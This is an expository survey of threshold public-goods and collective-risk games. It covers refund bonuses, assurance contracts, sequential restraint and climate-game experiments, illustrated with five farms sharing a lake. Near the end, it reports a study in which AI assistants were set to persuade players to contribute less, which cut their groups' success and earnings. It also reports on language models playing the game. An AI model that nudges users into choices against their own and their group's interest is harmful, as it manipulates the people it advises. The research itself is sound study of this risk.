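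A *refund bonus* goes further than a refund by paying people who offered to contribute to a project that failed. In Tabarrok's scheme, an entrepreneur offers everyone a contract. If enough people accept, each of them pays a price and the entrepreneur supplies the good. If too few accept, the entrepreneur pays a bonus to each person who did.

When the contract requires everyone to accept, accepting is a dominant strategy. Suppose a pledge to hold back takes effect only if all five farms sign it. A farm that signs gets 0.8 if the others all sign and 0.05 if any of them refuses, while a farm that refuses gets nothing either way. Even a farm that expects the pledge to fail does better by signing, so pessimism about the others gives no farm a reason to refuse.

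If the pledge needs only four signatures, this guarantee disappears. A farm that expects four others to sign does better by staying out, and Tabarrok finds that exactly the required number accept in a pure equilibrium. The scheme also works less well when people's valuations are private. If valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a profit-maximizing entrepreneur dealing with a large group would require about half of it to accept, and the contract would succeed only about half the time, even if the good cost nothing to produce.

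Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses with groups of ten. Each member privately learned what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and the group had two minutes to pledge 300. Members could see the running total but could not withdraw pledges. If the project failed, all groups received full refunds, and some also received a 20% bonus on either all their pledges or only those made in the first minute.

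| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a project failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Projects that came within one person's reach | 65% | 94% | 89% |

The last row shows the number of projects for which, at some point, a single member would have gained by paying the whole remaining amount. Bonuses brought many more projects to that point, as one would expect if bonuses eliminate the outcome in which everybody gives up. But of the 206 projects that got there with a bonus on all pledges, at least 73 failed. Members seem to have waited until time ran out for someone else to pay the rest, and the prospect of a bonus may have made them more willing to wait. The early bonus did slightly better, but the difference in funding rates between the two bonuses was not statistically significant.

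### When restraint can be partial or refunded

Graded restraint works at the lake because fertiliser adds up. Two farms that each leave out five bags help the water as much as one that leaves out ten. On the street where residents want a quiet Sunday morning, someone who mows for twenty minutes instead of an hour still wakes everybody, so partial restraint contributes nothing and the game remains all or nothing.

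Partial restraint is also harder to check. Neighbours can probably tell whether a farm uses fertiliser at all, but not whether it spread two bags or three. If all five farms leave out exactly eight, one hidden bag is enough to ruin the lake. They could aim for 45 bags to be safe, but then each farm could quietly use a few more without doing any damage, and the margin would invite the cheating that it was meant to absorb. (The farms would have a further reason for a margin if they weren't sure where the threshold lay.)

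Refunds are easy when people contribute money, since a fundraiser can hold it in an account and send it back. But a farm that went without fertiliser in spring can't recover the lost crop in autumn, and a company that pauses a project while its rivals carry on can't regain the lost time and market position when the pause collapses. A fund could pay compensation, but someone would have to value the losses, and the fund would need enough money to cover them. At the lake, up to three farms might hold back in vain, so the fund would need 0.6 in reserve. There may be no adequate sum for a lost lead over competitors, particularly if the lead would have lasted.

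Actors can get much of the protection of a refund by promising to hold back only if enough others promise too. Economists call this an *assurance contract*. In Tabarrok's example, a river is about to flood a town, and a low dike would be useless. The mayor asks everyone willing to work on the dike to come to the town hall, and work begins only if enough people turn up. Farms could likewise sign a pledge in winter that takes effect in spring only if it has four signatures. If too few farms sign, those that did lose only the time it took to sign.

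But the condition protects the farms only until the pledge takes effect. If one farm breaks its word in June, the other three bear a loss that nobody refunds. After signing, the farms worry about whether the others will keep their promise instead of whether they will join. The four signatories then face the same stag hunt as four named farms.

A conditional promise also doesn't stop a farm from waiting for four others to sign. The farms could write the pledge so that it takes effect only with all five signatures, which would make every farm pivotal. But suppose four have signed and the fifth refuses. The four can abandon the pledge and get nothing, or hold back anyway and get 0.8 each. If the fifth farm expects them to hold back anyway, it has no reason to sign.

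## Restraint in sequence and over time

In the games so far, each farm decides without seeing what the others do. Suppose instead that the five farms buy their supplies one after another, in an order they all know. Each farm sees the earlier choices, and no farm can change its choice later. Four farms must still hold back, and each farm that does gives up 0.2.

*Backward induction* solves a game like this by starting with the last player and working towards the first.

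1. The fifth farm holds back only if exactly three others have done so. Otherwise its restraint is either useless or unnecessary.
2. If all three earlier farms held back, the fourth farm can go ahead, because the fifth will then have to hold back. If only two did, the fourth holds back and can count on the fifth to follow.
3. By the same reasoning, the third farm goes ahead if both earlier farms held back, and holds back if only one did.
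4. The second farm goes ahead if the first held back, and holds back if the first went ahead.
5. The first farm therefore goes ahead and gets 1. The other four hold back and get 0.8 each.

All five farms follow the same rule, holding back if exactly one earlier farm has gone ahead. In general, a player holds back if exactly *n* − *k* earlier players have gone ahead, because every remaining player is then needed. If fewer have gone ahead, the player can go ahead too and rely on later players to hold back. If more have, it's too late to reach the threshold. So the first *n* − *k* players go ahead and the last *k* hold back.

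This leaves no tipping belief. All the farms would go ahead only if later farms refused to hold back when refusing hurts them. The farms also don't have to argue over which of them is exempt, because the first farm takes the exemption. The result holds for any cost below 1. The last four farms would still hold back at a cost of 0.5, which is too high for any symmetric equilibrium with restraint in the simultaneous game.

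But if the later farms can't see the first farm's choice, going first gives it no advantage. If choices aren't final, the second farm can also buy fertiliser and wait for the first to give in. And if farms can choose when to decide, each wants to be first, and two that buy fertiliser on the same morning ruin the lake.

In some other games, it helps if players don't know their place in the order. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) describes Gallice and Monzón's result that self-interested players can all contribute in a single round if they see only a sample of earlier choices and don't know their own position. At the lake, a farm doesn't need to know its position if it knows how many others have gone ahead.

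### Critical players in the laboratory

A player is *critical* if the group can no longer reach the threshold without them. A critical player may still depend on others. Once the first farm has gone ahead, the second is critical, but its restraint is wasted unless three more farms also hold back. It should hold back only if it thinks each of those three is at least 58% likely to follow, as with a farm in a named group of four. As each farm holds back, the figure falls to 45% for the third and 20% for the fourth, and the fifth doesn't have to trust anyone.

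In *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, Erev and Rapoport (1990) gave each member of a five-person group money to keep or contribute, and the group needed three contributions to provide the good. Groups did significantly better when members chose in turn and saw all earlier choices than when they chose privately. According to *Not It* (McEvoy, 2010), groups succeeded in 66.7% of trials, but play matched the backward-induction solution exactly in only 3 of 15.

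In a second experiment, Erev and Rapoport told some players only about earlier contributions and others only about earlier refusals. Groups that heard about refusals did significantly better. This may be because, when three of five players must contribute, a player who hears of two refusals knows that everyone left is needed. A player who hears of two contributions knows that the group needs one more, but not whether someone else could still provide it. Players who know their position in the sequence can work out one number from the other, so the kind of information affects only how easily they notice that their contribution is critical. In theory, players who see refusals gain nothing from also seeing contributions.

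In a later paper with the same main title, Rapoport and Erev (1994) again varied what players knew about earlier choices. Most players followed the equilibrium prediction when it was unique.

Critical players contribute more often than others in three sequential studies that Spiller and Bolle review. One of these, *Sequential Choice in a Step-Level Public-Goods Dilemma* (Chen, Au and Komorita, 1996), used groups of four and six students and varied both how critical a player was and how uncertain the outcome was. Uncertainty reduced cooperation when players were highly critical and slightly increased it when they were not. That seems reasonable, since a critical player who doubts the others may be wasting a contribution, while a less critical one may be insuring against their failure. A follow-up, *A Probabilistic Model of Criticality in a Sequential Public Good Dilemma*, makes a probabilistic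 prediction instead of the all-or-nothing one that Erev and Rapoport tested, and this prediction fits the data.

Outside the laboratory, people can often choose when to commit. Goren, Kurzban and Rapoport (2003), in *Social loafing vs. social enhancement*, studied groups of five whose members could contribute at any time during a round but couldn't withdraw their contributions. The members had 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 units, and the group needed 30. Groups succeeded 88.9% of the time in one session and 81.8% in the other. The same researchers let players withdraw contributions in a 2004 experiment, for which McEvoy reports success rates of 73.8% and 72.4%. Two sessions of each are too few to show that withdrawal alone caused the difference.

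Players in the 2003 experiment could commit to contributing but not to refusing, so nobody could claim an exemption by refusing first. McEvoy added the option to commit to refusing. Groups of ten had 60 seconds to decide whether to join a coalition, and everyone saw how many had joined, refused or not yet decided. If two people clicked within the same second, the software accepted only the first click and let the other person think again. Joining cost nothing if the coalition failed. Eighty students took part, half at each threshold, and groups changed every period.

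| | Three of ten required | Six of ten required |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of contributing | 7 | 15.08 |
| Periods in which a coalition formed | 50 of 52 | 32 of 52 |
| Coalitions with exactly the required number | 30% | 88% |
| Coalitions completed by the last person to decide | 4% | 41% |

When six members were required, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions refused to join, roughly as backward induction predicts. When three were required, most early deciders joined and most late ones refused. Each member of a successful coalition added 3 to everyone's earnings, including members beyond the number required. An unneeded member therefore lost 4 by joining in the game where joining cost less and about 12 in the game where it cost more. This may be why surplus members were much more common in the lower-cost game.

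In 33 of the periods that required six, the group reached a point where everyone still undecided was critical. These were the 20 failures and the 13 coalitions that the last person completed, so groups succeeded only 39% of the time after reaching this point. Individual critical players must have joined more often than that, because several often had to join in a row. Across both thresholds, 22 critical players refused and at least 15 joined. McEvoy set aside 151 decisions in which the player was critical or the coalition had already failed, so at most 129 critical players joined. The individual rate was therefore between 41% and 85%.

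Critical players who refused to join gave up money. With six required, a critical player who joined could expect about 11 if the others followed, compared with 8 if the coalition failed, but the four people who had already refused would then get 26 each. McEvoy suggests that some players may have blocked the coalition out of spite, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the larger payoff gap from that of the higher threshold. Cooper and Stockman (2002), in *Learning to Punish*, found that players in a three-person sequential game punished free riders more as they gained experience. Spite would take less from others at the lake, relative to what the spiteful player gives up. A critical farm would give up 0.8 to take 1 from the farm that went first, whereas McEvoy's players could give up about 3 to take 18 from each of four people.

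When there is a threshold, contributing in turn usually works better than contributing simultaneously. Normann and Rau (2015), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, found that it improved both provision and earnings in a two-player game, even though second movers often punished first movers who gave less than half of what was needed. Coats, Gronberg and Grosskopf (2009), in *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, also found it more efficient under a given refund rule. Without a threshold, contributing in turn can do harm; the economist Gächter cites a theoretical result by Varian in which people give less in sequence than simultaneously.

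Seeing other people's choices may help most when nearly everyone in the group must contribute. In *Individual Differences and Contribution Sequences in Threshold Public Goods* (Schüssler, Schüssler and Mühlbauer, 2018), 360 participants played ten rounds in groups of eight. Contributing cost about 0.23 of the benefit, and participants could contribute at any time but couldn't withdraw their contribution. When five had to contribute, seeing how many others had done so made little difference. When seven had to, groups without this information did much worse, and their success declined over the rounds.

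### Restraint has to be kept up

In these experiments, decisions are final once a round ends. That suits donations, which the fundraiser keeps even if the donor has second thoughts. In the multi-round games of climate research, players also can't take back money they have paid in. But a farm that holds back this year has to decide again next year. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, McEvoy and colleagues (2008) study this problem in coalitions whose members have joined but may not do what they promised.

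Suppose the farms play the lake game every year with no fixed end. Four farms hold back and the fifth is exempt. If one of the four stops holding back, the others eventually respond by using fertiliser permanently. Let δ be the weight a farm gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. At δ = 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90% as much as the same gain now.

If the lake turns foul in the same year that a farm leaves, the farm is worse off leaving however impatient it is, because it saves 0.2 and loses 1 at once. The four farms would hold back even in a known final year. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player would defect in a known final round and, by backward induction, in every earlier round too.

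Patience matters if the farm can leave and still enjoy clean water for a while. Suppose that one extra farm's runoff does its damage slowly, and that the lake stays clean for *T* years, until the others notice and go back to fertiliser themselves. A farm that stays gets 1 − *c* every year, and one that leaves gets 1 for *T* years and nothing afterwards:

Staying: (1 − c) + δ(1 − c) + δ²(1 − c) + … = (1 − c) / (1 − δ)

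Leaving: 1 + δ + … + δ^(T − 1) = (1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ)

Staying is at least as good as leaving if δ^T ≥ *c*. At the lake, δ must be at least 0.2 if the others respond after one year, and at least 0.72 if they take five. A farm with a δ of 0.6 would stay in the first case and leave in the second. Faster detection makes restraint easier to sustain, though even without detection the gain from leaving ends when the lake turns foul. The condition assumes that the others never return to restraint once they respond. If they return to it after a few years, a farm loses less by leaving, so the farms need more patience to stay.

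A farm must also be willing to hold back in unusually expensive years. Suppose restraint costs 1.5 in one exceptional year and 0.2 in every later year, and the lake turns foul as soon as the farm stops holding back. Restraint leaves the farm 0.5 worse off in the exceptional year, so it would not hold back in a one-year game. In the repeated game, it holds back if the future value of the clean lake makes up for that loss, which requires a δ of at least 0.385.

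None of this deters a surplus member from leaving. As in the one-year game, if all five farms hold back, any one can leave without losing the lake, because the other four still have good reason to keep holding back. McEvoy uses the same argument to show that a coalition larger than necessary is unstable.

The farms could threaten to all stop holding back if anyone leaves. If the surplus farm believed the threat, it would face the same condition as before, with *T* now the time it takes the others to notice. Each of the four would carry out the threat if it expected the other three to do so, since it couldn't save the lake alone. But the threat has the same weakness as a pledge that needs all five signatures, because the four would do better to keep holding back without the fifth.

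Even in a group of exactly four, a farm might leave in the hope that the exempt farm will replace it. If the lake would turn foul at once without a replacement, a farm gains on average by leaving when it thinks the chance of an immediate and lasting replacement is above 80%. The exempt farm would prefer that the farm that left come back, and each may wait for the other.

Taking turns can settle this. If the exemption passes to a different farm each year, each farm averages 0.84 over five years, and all of them know whose turn it is. Riyanto and Roy (2017), in *It's Your Turn*, found that people in three-person repeated threshold games took turns contributing without communicating when they had the same endowment. They seldom did so when their endowments were private or when taking turns was inefficient. Farms with similar costs might therefore arrive at a rotation by themselves, but farms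 that can't see each other's costs would probably have to negotiate one.

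## The collective-risk dilemma

A farm that goes on using fertiliser keeps its extra profit even if the lake turns foul. In a *collective-risk dilemma*, players can also lose whatever they kept if their group misses its target.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues designed the game with climate policy in mind in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six people each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account and then sees what the others put in. The target is €120, half of all the money in the group. If the account holds that much after the tenth round, the players take home what they have left. If not, they lose it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. Nobody gets a contribution back either way. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution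 in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 experiment that repeats the 90% version, money from successful groups went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

Nobody can leave this game with more than €40. The players can only choose between a certain cost and a gamble.

### When an equal share beats the gamble

Let *q* be the loss probability. If all *n* players give an equal share of the target *T*, each keeps *E* − *T*/*n* of an endowment *E*. If nobody gives anything, each can expect (1 − *q*)*E*. The equal share is therefore better when

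q > T / (nE)

The right-hand side is the target as a fraction of the group's total endowment. Here it is 120/240, or one half.

| Loss probability | Each player keeps if all give €20 | Each player expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | Half |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | Few |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None |

When the risk of loss is 10%, a group does best by giving nothing, so missing the target isn't in itself a mistake. At 50%, giving nothing and meeting the target pay the same on average, though a cautious player would prefer the certain €20 from meeting it. It is harder to explain why half of the groups failed at 90%.

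*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) found a similar failure rate at the same risk, with 6 of 15 groups of six failing in the first game of its experiment. Groups can give a lot and still fail. In one of the 2016 groups, five players gave €80 between them and the sixth gave €22, which left the account €18 short. Members of such a group can expect to take home an average of €2.30 each, less than the €4 they could have expected if nobody had given anything.

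When the loss probability is below 1, contributions in a pure-strategy equilibrium add up to either zero or exactly the target, as in a provision-point game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that no player in such an equilibrium gives more than *qE*, because anyone who had to give more would do better to give nothing and risk the loss.

At 90% the limit is €36, so four players could reach the target alone by giving €30 each. They would each keep €10, still more than the expected €4, while the other two would each keep all €40. At 50% the limit is €20, and the group needs a full share from everyone. A higher risk gives the players more reason to reach the target, but it also allows some of them to free ride.

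### Losses, wasted gifts and a running total

In the collective-risk dilemma, the benefit of meeting the target is a fraction *q* of what a player has kept, rather than a fixed reward as in a provision-point game. A player who has already given a lot therefore has less to protect.

Giving €2 to a group that then fails also costs less than €2 in expectation, because the giver might have lost the money anyway. The expected cost is €1.80 when the risk is 10%, but only €0.20 when it is 90%. High risk therefore lowers the expected cost of a wasted gift, as a partial refund would, although no money comes back.

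A higher risk also lowers the amount of trust the players need. Suppose each decides at the start to give either €20 or nothing, so that one defector is enough to make the group miss its target. Giving is worthwhile if the chance that all five others give is at least (1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the risk. At a risk of 90%, each of the others must be at least 64% likely to give. At 75%, each must be at least 80% likely to give, and at 50% a player would have to be certain that all five would give.

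In the actual game, players don't have to commit at the start. They can watch the account fill up, and the money they have already paid in no longer affects what they should do next. Suppose the account is €2 short in the last round, and a player with €22 left knows that nobody else will pay. Paying leaves €20 for certain. Refusing leaves an expected €2.20 if the risk is 90%, and €19.80 if it is 10%. So a group this close to the target should pay the last €2 at all three risk levels, even at 10%, where it should not have started contributing.

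Six players can add at most €24 per round, so a group with less than €96 before the last round can't reach the €120 target, and its members should stop paying.

Players who see that someone will have to make up the shortfall can contribute little at first and leave it to others. Huynh and colleagues mention simulations by Abou Chakra and Traulsen in which players who always give a fair share lose out to players who contribute little at first and make up for it later. If everybody starts this way, the shortfall may become too large to make up.

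All of this depends on the risk dropping abruptly at €120. Eleven groups played a version in which the loss probability fell steadily as the account filled, from 90% when it was empty to zero at the target. None of them reached €120, compared with 7 of 11 groups that faced the abrupt drop. They gave €87 on average and accepted the remaining risk, which was reasonable because the last few euros would have reduced it only slightly. But a group that mistakes an abrupt drop for a gradual one will stop too early.

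### Why high risk and small groups help

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, study a version of the dilemma in a large population. People play in randomly formed groups of *n*. Each member contributes either a fraction *c* of an endowment or nothing, and if fewer than *k* contribute, everyone in the group risks losing what they have left. People tend to copy those who earn more.

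As at the lake, contributing pays if the chance of being pivotal is high enough, but that chance must now exceed *c*/*q*, which Santos and Pacheco call the cost-to-risk ratio. (Their formula charges contributors the full cost even when the disaster happens, so it leaves out the cheapness of wasted gifts at high risk.)

To see the effect of the ratio in the lake example, suppose that four of the five farms must still hold back at a cost of 0.2, but that missing the threshold now makes a foul lake likely rather than certain.

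| Chance that the lake turns foul if the threshold is missed | Cost-to-risk ratio | Tipping belief | Best symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.50 | none | 0 |

Halving the risk has the same effect as doubling the cost. When the risk is below about 47%, the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to hold back.

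A large population that starts below the tipping belief stays below it, but Santos and Pacheco find that a small one can cross it by chance. They simulate 50 people who play in groups of six, where three must contribute at a cost of 0.1. These people sometimes copy the wrong person or change behaviour at random. When the risk is high, such errors eventually push the population past the tipping point, and it spends most of its time with a majority contributing, whatever share contributed at the start.

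Smaller groups do better in the model because each member is more likely to be pivotal. With a cost-to-risk ratio of 0.1 and a rule that half the group must contribute, contributions in groups of four spread once about 4% of people contribute, and they settle at about 80%. In groups of twelve, contributions spread only once 27% of people contribute, and they settle at about 65%. If the threshold stays at two contributors whatever the group size, small groups need a higher share of contributors before contributions spread, but they still settle at a higher level.

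Santos and Pacheco also let groups of different sizes overlap, as alliances and treaties do, with a few members belonging to many groups. This raises the stable level of contributions further. A fixed threshold is easier for large groups to reach, and the successful contributors at their centres set an example for the small groups around them.

Santos and Pacheco conclude that several local agreements may work better than a world summit. That follows if each small group faces its own loss and can avert it alone, as five farms protecting their own lake can. But the benefits of a stable climate can't be confined to five countries, and small agreements that all succeed locally could still add up to too little. This objection has less force for the problems Santos and Pacheco have in mind, which are regional, with high risk and strict requirements.

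The 2016 experiment compared groups of six with groups of 18, whose target was three times as high so that each player's equal share stayed at €20. In the first game, 60% of the small groups and 33% of the large ones reached the target. The small groups still succeeded more often in the third game, but Milinski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by then. The direction of the difference fits the model, but 15 groups of each size are too few to be conclusive.

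The model also holds the risk fixed while behaviour changes. A more recent paper, *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, lets people's perception of the risk change too. This could matter a good deal, because a group that has made progress may start to think the danger has passed.

### Rich players, poor players and pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, had 240 students play with a 50% probability of loss. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it contributed €2 per round from each player's money. In the unequal groups, it contributed €4 per round from three players' money and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" began round four with €28 each and the "rich" with €40. Every group's account held €36 at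 that point.

After rounds three and seven, half the groups could also make non-binding pledges about how much they would give in the remaining rounds.

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The equal groups did better than most of the 2008 groups had at the same risk, perhaps partly because of the forced rounds. After those rounds, each player had €34 left and needed to give another €14 to end up with €20, whereas giving nothing more was worth €17 on average. The break-even risk had fallen from 50% to 41%.

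Inequality made an equal split unattractive to the poorer half of the group. A poor player who gave €14 from €28 would keep €14, the same as the expected value of the gamble. A rich player who gave €14 would keep €26, compared with an expected €20 from the gamble. If each rich player gave €20 and each poor player gave €8, everyone would finish with €20.

Successful groups came close to this without explicitly agreeing to. Over the whole game, including the forced rounds, their rich and poor members contributed about the same. In failing groups, the rich gave €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Already in round four, rich players put in €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. After the game, 90% of the poor and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have given more during the active rounds. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2023 study of the same kind of game,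 also reports that the poor contributed disproportionately.

Pledges seem to have worked because people kept them. For the last three rounds, the equal groups promised €29.60 on average and paid €30, while the unequal groups promised €32.60 and paid €31.80. But the samples are small, and if pledges had no effect, the jump from two successes to six among unequal groups would still arise by chance about one time in twelve.

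*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment, suggests that communication helps cooperative players endure a growing shortfall without giving up, but does not sway committed free riders. This could decide the result in a game where the account fills slowly.

Intermediate targets can also keep people from leaving their contributions to the end. In another version of the game, players could contribute only from their spending money, and only their savings were at risk, with a 90% chance of loss. Rich players had €40 to spend and €60 in savings, and poor players had half as much of each. The final target was again €120. A group of six poor players therefore had to contribute all its spending money to reach the target, and no such group did. All the rich groups succeeded, as did about 60% of the groups with three rich and three poor players.

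Other groups in the same experiment also had to collect €60 by the end of round five. If they missed that target, they faced a 20% chance in each later round of losing a tenth of everything they had. Contributions rose to a peak in round five, then dropped. Three of nine poor groups now reached the final target, along with two-thirds of the mixed groups. In the mixed groups, rich players made up for what the poor did not give, which they hadn't done without the earlier deadline. The deadline mainly affected the first half of the game, and the gains at the end were modest.

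### AI assistants that advise the players

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant could persuade people to contribute (*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, 2026). They recruited 1,283 adults online for 307 games, mostly in groups of five. Each game had five rounds, and each round was a complete collective-risk dilemma. Each player got 10 new tokens per round, the target was 6 per player, and a group that fell short had an 80% chance of losing its remaining tokens. Reaching the target was worthwhile because this risk was above the break-even level of 60%.

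Players in the control groups just chose how much to give. The others made a first choice, then read a fixed message or chatted with an assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. Some assistants urged players to give more, and others urged them to give less. Half of each kind adapted their arguments to the player's answers to a questionnaire about how they liked to divide money with others.

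| | Targets met, out of five | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.75 | 6.30 |
| Fixed message urging more | 3.76 | 6.35 |
| Assistant urging more | 4.29 | 6.62 |
| Assistant urging more, adapted to the player | 4.20 | 6.57 |
| Assistant urging less | 2.54 | 5.62 |
| Assistant urging less, adapted to the player | 2.04 | 5.41 |

The cooperative assistants had most of their effect in the first round. The selfish ones kept contributions down throughout, and their groups earned less. Players with the adapted selfish assistant earned an average bonus of $0.49, compared with $0.68 in the control groups.

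Møller and colleagues see this asymmetry as a danger of persuasive AI, but some of it may come from the design. The selfish assistants typically asked for cuts of two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones asked for one more token. The control groups also met three-quarters of their targets unaided, which left more room to lower that share than to raise it.

The threshold also increases the damage. The control groups gave 6.30 tokens per player when they needed 6, so a small decline was enough to make them miss the target. The adapted selfish assistant reduced contributions by 14% but reduced the number of targets met by 46%, so the same advice would have looked much less harmful in a game without a threshold.

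### Language models as players

Huynh and colleagues had five language models play the 2008 game instead of people, at loss probabilities from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In the basic version, each group consisted of six copies of one model. The table shows averages over all eleven risk levels, except in the second column. A group that always did what was best for it would earn 25.5 per player.

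| Model (developer) | Contribution per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Apart from Grok, the models contributed about €20 at every positive level of risk, which was far too much at 10% risk and about right at 90%. Four of the five gave at least €18 even when the risk was zero. Grok kept contributing after the target was secured. Qwen usually gave €2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which wasted its earlier contributions.

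The wording of the prompt affected how much the models contributed. In the basic version, the models were told that the group "must" reach the target, but not what a player should aim for. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about €20 at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk. Yet three of the models, including Claude and Gemini, mostly answered correctly when asked directly which plan would earn more.

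Groups that aimed for exactly €120 had no margin for error. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when a copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok contributed more than the target required, so they could still reach it with a copy of Qwen in the group.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens when users keep the models that earn more and drop the rest. Within a group, whoever gives less earns more, since everyone shares the same result. If the whole population is a single group of six, selection therefore favours the lowest contributor, and at a 90% risk groups reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models were picked at random. But competition can reward restraint in a population of 30 that keeps forming new groups, where Gemini's strategy of giving exactly its fair share wins at moderate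 and high risk.

The models' play reveals little about how people behave. Human groups succeeded half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%, whereas most of the models hardly responded to the level of risk. A researcher who used the models as stand-ins for people would conclude that the central variable in the game doesn't matter. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the game, and the basic prompt gave its name.

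They aren't much better as a model of firms, which have owners, debts and rivals and can go bankrupt. The results are relevant to the narrower case of organisations that let models like these act for them. Even there, Huynh and colleagues tested only one model per developer, in English, with ten games in each condition. Changing the instruction about the goal also changed some of the results.

### From students to organisations

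Most of the human players were students with €40 each, and companies and governments may behave quite differently when billions are at stake. Tavoni and colleagues themselves advise caution, because climate damage is partly gradual and some countries stand to lose much more than others.

In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski replies that the game captures the basic interaction even though real negotiations are more complicated. "It could be a huge mistake to dismiss our findings," he said. But his view of the game is a judgement that no experiment with students could establish.

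In theory, multiplying every sum in the game by a million would leave the break-even risk at one half, because it depends only on the ratio of the target to the group's wealth. But larger stakes could change how people feel about the gamble. A company that wouldn't survive the loss might pay to avoid a 30% risk, even though taking the gamble would leave it better off on average. So there is some reason to expect the direction of an effect, such as more restraint at higher risk, to carry over to real groups, but much less reason to expect half of them to fail at a 90% risk.

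Organisations also act through people who answer to others. The 2016 experiment is the closest test of this. Fifteen of its 45 groups each had 18 students, who formed six "countries" of three. One member of each country, the representative, decided how much of the country's €120 to contribute. The target was €360 and the loss probability was 90%. Each group played three games. The computer chose the first representatives at random, and the countries could re-elect or replace their representatives after each of the first two games.

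In the first game, the representatives contributed a smaller share of the target than people playing for themselves in groups of six, and 33% of the representatives' groups reached the target, compared with 60% of the groups of six. The representatives were chosen at random, so their character can't explain the difference. Acting for others in front of an audience apparently made people more competitive.

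The representatives whom countries re-elected after the first game had given less than those they voted out. Of the 42 selfish representatives who won re-election, 34 gave less than a fair share again in the next game. But fair-minded representatives increasingly made up the shortfall, and by the third game 10 of the 15 groups had enough to cover it.

Milinski and colleagues use *extortion* for the selfish strategy of reliably giving less than the others, but not so little that they would do better to let the group fail. At a 90% risk, if one player gives nothing, the other five can still reach the target by giving €24 each. They then keep €16 each, compared with an expected €4 if they also give nothing and the group fails. At a 50% risk, they would expect to keep €20 each by giving nothing, so the same player would cause the group to fail.

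This result is mildly discouraging for anyone hoping that organisations would do better than students, though the gap seen in the first game had narrowed by the end. The experiment was still very different from a boardroom, because each representative answered to two anonymous classmates and the consequences lasted less than an hour.

Every player in the experiment also knows the loss probability, whereas organisations would disagree about it. Suppose three players think it is 90% and three think it is 10%. The first three would each pay up to €36 to avert the loss and the other three up to €4. These amounts add up to exactly the €120 target, so the group could reach it only if the more worried players gave nearly everything. In general, if players differ only in their estimates of the risk, the group can reach the target only if the *average* estimate is at least *T*/(*nE*).

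Delay makes restraint even harder. In the experiments, the people who pay also collect the benefit, usually within the hour. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013), Jacquet and colleagues examined benefits that go to later generations. In the version with separate savings, a rich player gives €20 to protect €60 from a 90% risk. If the €60 belonged to someone in the next generation, the gift would be worthwhile only to a player who valued that person's money at 37% or more of their own. For a poor player giving €20 to protect €30, the figure would be 74%.

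And all the players in these games know that €120 is enough.

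## Uncertainty about where the threshold lies

Outside the laboratory, players rarely know the exact threshold. Many fish stocks have a critical minimum size, but nobody knows what it is, and nobody can observe the stock directly. One widely discussed estimate puts the critical concentration of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) mention both cases in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* and distinguish uncertainty about where the threshold lies from uncertainty about how much players would lose by crossing it. In their model, players still cooperate when they are unsure how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapses when they know too little about where the threshold lies.

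### How a wide range brings back the prisoner's dilemma

In the earlier lake example with partial restraint, the five farms must leave out 40 of their 50 bags of fertiliser. If fertiliser becomes more valuable, so that each bag left out costs a farm 0.08 instead of 0.02, leaving out eight bags each is still an equilibrium, because a farm that spread one more bag would gain 0.08 but lose a lake worth 1.

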